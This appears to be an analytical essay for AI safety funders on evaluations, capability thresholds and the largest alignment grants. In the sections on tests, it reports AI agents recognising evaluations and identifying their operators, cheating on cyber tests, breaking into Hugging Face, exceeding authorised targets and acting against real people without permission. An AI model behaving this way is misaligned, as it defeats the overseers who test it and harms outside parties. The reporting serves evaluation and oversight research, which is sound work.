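The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, based its Safeguarded AI programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. One part of the programme involved building mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Another, Technical Area 2, would develop AI that could use them. ARIA planned to fund Technical Area 2 through a single £18 million grant to a new organisation.

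ARIA cancelled the grant shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that Dalrymple had come to think the agency would more likely than not choose no team. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because successive frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon "come online" by default.

ARIA expanded the work on mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple has since handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, who wrote the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA now plans to turn the tools into open infrastructure and will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in both fields already describe much of the relevant world mathematically, so the objection about world models is weaker there.

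A funder that expects others to reach a capability threshold without its help should pay for work that won't happen otherwise, and ARIA did roughly that. Claude finished the Fermat proof about nine months after the announcement, so the forecast has held up well for writing proofs. The cancelled grant would also have paid for an organisation with unusually strong governance, and the programme must now rely more on commercial companies' models. This reliance matters less for proofs than for world models, because experts still have to judge world models.

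## Evidence on evaluations from measurements and decisions

An evaluation reduces risk only if it detects something important and somebody acts on the result, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Its value can therefore jump once it is good enough for a developer to act on, and drop once models are too capable for it to reveal much.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and releasing a flawed model does 100 units of harm. A safeguard would prevent that harm but would cost 15 units in delay and lost sales. Without a test, the developer should release the model as it is, because the expected harm is only 10 units.

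The developer could also run a test that catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, the expected loss is still 10 units and the test is worth nothing. If every alarm triggers the safeguard, the developer uses it 12.5% of the time and releases an undetected flaw 2% of the time. The expected loss falls to 3.9 units, so the test is worth 6.1 units.

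The test is also worth nothing if the safeguard costs only 2 units. Even a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of a flaw, so at that cost the developer should add the safeguard to every model without waiting for a result.

With the 15-unit safeguard, a test that catches a share d of flawed models and raises false alarms on a share f of sound ones is worth 8.5d − 13.5f, provided the developer acts on alarms. A developer that counts all the harm should act if an alarm means at least a 15% chance of a flaw, but one that would bear only 30 of the 100 units of harm itself will act only if the chance is at least 50%. The last two columns show what society gains from the test for each developer, with d at 80%.

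| False alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Value if the developer counts all the harm | Value if it counts 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 18% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 31% | 4.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 47% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 64% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0% | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The value rises gradually when the developer counts all the harm, but in the last column it jumps from zero to 5.6 when the false alarm rate drops below about 9%. That jump comes from the developer's incentives, so a law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause could remove it without anybody improving the test.

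There is a second step, downwards, if models learn to recognise the test and it catches fewer of the flawed ones. With false alarms at 5%, the developer that counts 30% of the harm stops acting on alarms once it notices that detection has fallen below 45%, although the test would still be worth 3.2 units to society. If it doesn't notice the decline, it will go on trusting models that pass.

### Tests that models have outgrown

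Developers often argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, and they cite tests that the model fails as evidence. This argument no longer holds once models start to pass the tests.

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch's replacement, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Unsolved problems can test more capable models, but each is a reliable test only until it is solved, because later models may have seen the solution in training.

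Tests that bear more directly on danger have also been saturating, and METR's older tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer could hardly use that result to show that the model could not do a week's work.

Anthropic had relied partly on tests to rule out that earlier models had reached one of its capability thresholds, but Opus 4.6 maxed out those tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reports that Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey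 of its own staff than a test they can repeat.

Harder tests are possible but expensive. According to the same essay, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If tasks had to get longer as fast as METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months, timing the same number of people and tasks would cost roughly ten times as much a year later. Each attempt would then take a specialist eight weeks, and models would improve in the meantime. The essay predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027.

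METR moved to harder tasks for its November update, but in it Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. An error of that size matters little for forecasting but a lot for a company deciding whether its latest model has crossed a capability threshold.

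Scores also depend on how evaluators run the test. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports 62.7% under its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the most capable models seem to be improving. A failing score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators gave the model as much help as a determined user would.

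Better tests can't fully solve this problem because, as the essay on benchmarks points out, an accurate measurement of a dangerous model won't be reassuring. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability may have a poor test or a dangerous model, and it has to respond before it knows which.

### Models that recognise tests, and tests that disagree

Tests of a model's behaviour are also less reliable when the model can recognise them. In early 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. In July, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Test results can overstate a model's capabilities if it cheats, or understate them if it fails on purpose.

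Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0%, but the rate rose when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which is a reason to be cautious about other perfect scores. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But that September, AISI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

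Both results could be right, since the two tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI's test is good evidence that the company dealt with behaviour similar to what it had just seen. AISI's result is a reason to doubt that the improvement extends to every other kind of behaviour. A developer who ran only OpenAI's test would have no reason to test further.

Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without misbehaving. If users then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of them.

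Testing capable models can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. A funder who pays for tests of the most dangerous capabilities may now also need to pay for secure places to run them.

### A result that changed what OpenAI did

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including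 GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The evaluation was useful because OpenAI acted on it within a day, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

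Despite the rating, OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. The benefit of the August finding therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and models are generally becoming harder to oversee. AISI had also announced in February an automated technique for breaking the safeguards of the best-defended systems.

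AISI published its own findings about the model in December. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the design went through a security review and included no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

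AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result came nearly four months after OpenAI had started acting on that rating, so it probably had more effect outside the company than inside it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. It is too early to tell whether they will, but if they do, the test will have reduced risk even though it had no effect on the models' release.

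### How much warning a test gives

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test, Zero Energy, to last "for a lot longer". AISI built Zero Energy after April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, while the next-best model averaged 16. Counting steps showed which models were getting close before most of them could finish.

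The security company Irregular gets a similar effect by grading its challenges. The scores for FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
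| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Judged only by whether a model compromised the network, Zero Energy showed no sign of danger with one model and had no room left to measure the next. Irregular's tests measured a large improvement and can still measure another. Evaluators can therefore delay the step down by covering a wide range of difficulty, although the Elite level will be useful only until models pass it regularly.

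### Anthropic's thresholds and goals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally linked capability thresholds to safeguards the company had to have in place, so that a test result would determine what the company did next. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows how difficult this was in practice. A review after the first year found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

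By February 2026, the measurements had become a more serious problem. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a test that is becoming less reliable, and it resembles adding the 2-unit safeguard to every model.

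Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the new version, if a model reaches the automated research threshold, the company is committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of what Anthropic intends to achieve over the coming months and years, and the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

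In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can check goals like these more easily than a claim about risk, but starting a project shows only that somebody is working on the problem. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

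Anthropic may now have reached the research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, though assessments differ. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets the threshold when overall AI progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this standard. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already met it, based on findings from METR, which had spent months investigating the company with unusually deep access. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

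Nobody outside Anthropic can settle how much AI has accelerated its AI R&D. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

It isn't clear how much depends on knowing exactly when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic has already published its roadmap goals and says it intends to meet them. If it would do the same work at the same speed on either side of the threshold, even a perfect measurement of the crossing would not reduce risk. The finding would matter more if it led Anthropic to slow down, which the policy allows, or led a government to step in.

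### Whether evaluations only buy time

The case for early, incremental benefits is stronger for evals than for the other two agendas. OpenAI tightened its security because of preliminary results, and each cyber test gives defenders some idea of what to expect. Neither benefit required a complete theory of how models work or a proof that a model was safe.

The opposing argument is that the test may only postpone the danger, because an alarm can stop a dangerous model without producing a safe one. In Gan's model of a single AI company, safety research at its normal share of compute halves later danger about every eight months, so an alarm that leads to a three-month pause would reduce the danger by about 23%. There would be no reduction if the company had no useful alignment work to do during the pause, or if a less careful rival overtook it in that time.

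Evals therefore partly complement the other agendas. Extra time helps most when alignment research is on the steep part of its curve. A funder who thinks every alignment method is far below its threshold should expect less from a short pause, and might instead value evals for evidence that could persuade governments to impose a much longer one.

Evals also help alignment researchers by showing whether a method works. A researcher trying to stop agents from exceeding their instructions can do much more with a test that gives one model 48% and another 0% than with an impression that the second is better behaved. This benefit lasts as long as the test measures the behaviour itself and developers haven't trained models just to pass it. Evals therefore contribute to solving alignment, but researchers still have to invent the methods being tested.

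Evaluations start being useful early, but they need constant upkeep. A capability test may be obsolete within months, whereas engineers can use a verified library for years, and each replacement test tends to cost more than the last. Before paying for a test, a funder could ask the developer to write down what it would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the two answers are the same, the test won't make that developer's models any safer, and the funder should pay for it only if somebody else would act on the result.

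## Where money and researchers go now, and what experts rank highest

A funder should make a few very large grants if it expects a threshold and spread the money if it expects diminishing returns. Funders of alignment research have recently done both.

### The largest known grants

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 it planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million per area. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* sought both safety techniques for AI agents near human level and techniques that could scale to superintelligence.

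Larger sums have gone to single organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which developed methods for using AI systems safely even if they try to escape control. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to FAR.AI, another research nonprofit. In July 2026, Coefficient promised $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment theory. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

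| Recipient or programme | Main funders | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million, part of it conditional |
| 2025 call for research proposals | Open Philanthropy | $40 million planned |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $30 million |
| The Alignment Project | British government, OpenAI and others | £27 million |

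Adding these sums up would give a misleading total, because some of FAR.AI's money may have come from the 2025 call.

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of spreading money. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. Even if they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, although the project offers up to £1 million and occasionally more. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, arguing that nobody knows which approaches will last as AI improves, so outsiders should do work uncorrelated with what companies are doing. This is the usual case for diversification, and it holds whether or not any one approach has a threshold.

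Some grants are far smaller. Manifund, a funding platform, lists a pending offer of $15,000 to put AI safety mathematics into the proof language Lean.

Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, is a starting point for finding out who funded whom. Working out how much money goes to interpretability, formal verification and evals is much harder. The largest grants go to organisations that work on several agendas, and AI companies, which employ many of the people who do interpretability and evals, don't usually publish those budgets. Much of the recent progress in formal verification came from companies proving ordinary software correct. Counting only safety grants would miss most of that work, but total verification spending includes a lot that has nothing to do with alignment.

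### Where the researchers are

Staff numbers could show how companies divide their research effort, which their budgets don't. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field's agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability. It also lists some of the people associated with this work, but counting them would be a poor way to improve the estimate because they include Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers.

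The estimated range is so wide that the true number could rise from 35 to 55 and still fall within it.

Fellowships, which train new researchers, publish more detail. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors listed by the fellowships MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each entry with research themes to see what the field is training people to do, and treated each project as a bet by the senior researcher who proposed it.

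Research themes overlap, which makes each theme's share hard to interpret. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for its spring programme. One, on detecting internal signs of deception and stopping an AI agent before it acts, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a tally by theme would count it three times.

Fellowship projects also give little evidence of whether the field's leaders believe alignment has a high threshold. A mentor has to offer something a newcomer can finish in a few months, so even a mentor who believes in a ten-year programme will propose a small piece of it.

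### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, which spread £27 million across dozens of grants, and some of the people who ran it are now in charge of the largest concentrated grant.

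Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants good reasons to believe it will be aligned. Its researchers hope to find these reasons in a better scientific account of how neural networks learn and in proofs about training methods. For example, a proof might show that, with enough training and data, training by debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Resolution plans to prove this under simplifying assumptions, since it does not expect to prove it for real neural networks, and then to make actual training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

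The launch announcement describes a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", but any one of which would increase confidence if it succeeded. That makes the bets substitutes, but the founders also expect them to complement each other. Learning theory might identify when intervention in training matters most without showing what to change, and research on overseeing AI could then show what to change. If this works, two partial successes could be very valuable together, as they were when the Manhattan Project's engineers used one method to finish enriching uranium that another had partly enriched.

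Resolution's case for being large rests on both kinds of threshold. Its founders argue that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, which is a capability threshold. They also say that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Doing so would take engineers, a great deal of computing power, and security good enough for companies to share their best models. A small team has to pay for much of that security before it gets any access, so this kind of research probably achieves little below some minimum budget. A large organisation can spread the cost over several lines of research.

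These arguments support having a minimum size but don't establish what it should be. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, about as many as worked on all of pragmatic interpretability in 2025, but 20 might be enough.

The bets may also fail together. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, but is not confident that automation will work in time. Suppose it pursues five bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If the bets are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But suppose all five depend on automation, which has a 50% chance of working, and each has a 20% chance of success if it works. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%.

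Resolution's plans have some drawbacks for other organisations. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may hire people who would otherwise have founded new groups. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. The grant includes a small budget for funding outside research, which should offset these drawbacks slightly.

### What releases the last $52 million

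Resolution says that Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs.

This resembles staged funding, because the funder keeps some of the money until it learns more. But Coefficient will learn mainly whether Resolution can use the money, and much less about whether the research is working. Coefficient need not pay for positions Resolution can't fill, but if Resolution hires everyone it wants, it could qualify for the full sum even if all its theories turn out to be wrong.

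Funding without conditions based on results could be sensible for research that might show no results until late, as it was for LIGO's funder. In any case, such conditions could have saved Coefficient at most $52 million, about a third of the total. Funding in stages is most useful when the first stage is cheap, and here the first stage costs twice as much as the second.

Funders will face a more important decision later, if Resolution's founders can show that AI helps them pursue many investigations at once. The founders then plan to seek at least ten times their initial target of $100 million to $150 million. Funders will have results to look at by then, but those results could mislead them. An automated research group might prove hundreds of theorems without making anyone more confident that a superintelligent AI would be safe. Before committing $1 billion, a funder could slip subtle errors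 into some of the research and see how many Resolution's people and AI systems catch.

Resolution says it would also value discovering why alignment is hard. Convincing evidence of an obstacle might persuade companies or governments to slow down, so the grant could be useful even if every bet failed. This benefit, like that of evals, depends on people acting on bad news.

### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

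A billion-dollar round is plausible only because many people expect AI to make its investors and employees very rich. Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He compares that to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. This projection covers giving to all causes, and nobody has committed the money to alignment.

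Anthropic has since gone public, but its share price could fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could reduce funding from old and new sources at the same time.

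Another comment in Chen's essay suggests that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a fair point if the crash comes from slow progress, which would give researchers more time. But shares could also fall for another reason. In Chen's example, a government shuts down one company in favour of another's model. Development would then continue while much of the money for safety disappeared.

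A crash would hurt research with a threshold most. If the money stops, a team that finds and fixes faults one at a time keeps what it has achieved, but a programme that needed two more years may have produced nothing useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash in each two-year period. A six-year programme that needs new money throughout then has a 73% chance of avoiding one. If the chance is 30%, that falls to 34%. A donor who wants to pay for a long programme could sell the shares now and set the cash aside, which would secure the funding but give up any further gains.

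Stan raises a different concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood, for example, helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Resolution chose to stay outside the companies partly so it could speak out forcefully if it found only obstacles. If such a warning slowed AI development, it could make Resolution's future donors poorer.

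### What experts ranked highest

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to find out where $10 million would do the most good. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew well. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers rated at least one area.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas with enough responses.

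| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evals for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evals for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Mechanistic understanding of how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 12 |
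| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Evals ranked highest in the survey, applied interpretability ranked well, and formal verification and detailed analysis of circuits ranked poorly. The exact ranks mean little, because only three people rated the evals in second place, and those evals would have dropped to 30th if one of the three had given both scores two points lower. Most of the people invited had written important papers in the areas on the list, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell how many were rating their own work.

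Testing whether AI can automate AI research went unranked because too few people rated that area. Anthropic and METR have since spent months trying to measure this ability.

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about thresholds, and their method disadvantages research with a high threshold. If everyone agreed that an agenda was vital but would achieve nothing with less than $100 million, it would score 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, giving it a promise score of 5. Only one of the 76 ranked areas scored lower. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged research that needs more than $10 million, and say they wanted to measure the value of near-term contributions rather than grand challenges.

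They separately listed areas with high importance and much lower tractability, which they thought would probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Most of these areas involved security, such as controlling who can access a model, but the list also included mechanistic understanding of how models reason. A threshold would produce this kind of gap between importance and tractability, but the gap could equally come from a problem on which $10 million buys steady but very slow progress.

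Experts disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which is close to what supporters of full understanding do. The published average and variance imply that four or five of the seven raters gave it a 4 or 5, the others gave it a 1 or 2, and none chose the neutral score of 3. People might split like this if some believed that a complete map of a network is achievable and others thought a partial one useless, but seven ratings can't establish the reason.

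*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later and larger survey, doesn't help with this question because it covers risks instead of research. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts gave their views on 24 risks. They expected the most severe harms over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Evals bear directly on dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, but no alignment agenda can do much about competition between companies.

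### Where rankings and spending part ways

Funders and experts broadly agree about evals. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million to researchers building realistic tests of AI agents, and that companies and government institutes also work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but they still thought evals had too little money. Experts also preferred applied interpretability to circuit analysis several months before Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift.

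Resolution's grant went the other way. The matches below are approximate, because Resolution and the survey divide up the field differently.

| One of Resolution's interests | Closest area in the survey | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI through debate | Debate | 32 |
| How networks develop during training | Developmental interpretability | 50 |
| Theory of agents | Embedded agency | 59 |
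| Theory of learning | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 |

Coefficient's largest technical safety grant therefore went mostly to the kind of work that the surveyed experts rated middling or poor. Coefficient may still agree with the experts, because they were asked about $10 million and it is spending up to 16 times as much. They also answered before AI systems had shown that they could settle open problems in mathematics, which is central to Resolution's plan. The low tractability score for formal verification is similarly out of date, because AI can now write most of the proofs.

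Another possibility is that the experts were right and more money won't make these theories useful. A better survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same people what an agenda would achieve with $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Experts who believed in a threshold would expect little from the first three sums and a great deal from the last, while those who thought a larger grant wouldn't help would expect little from all four.
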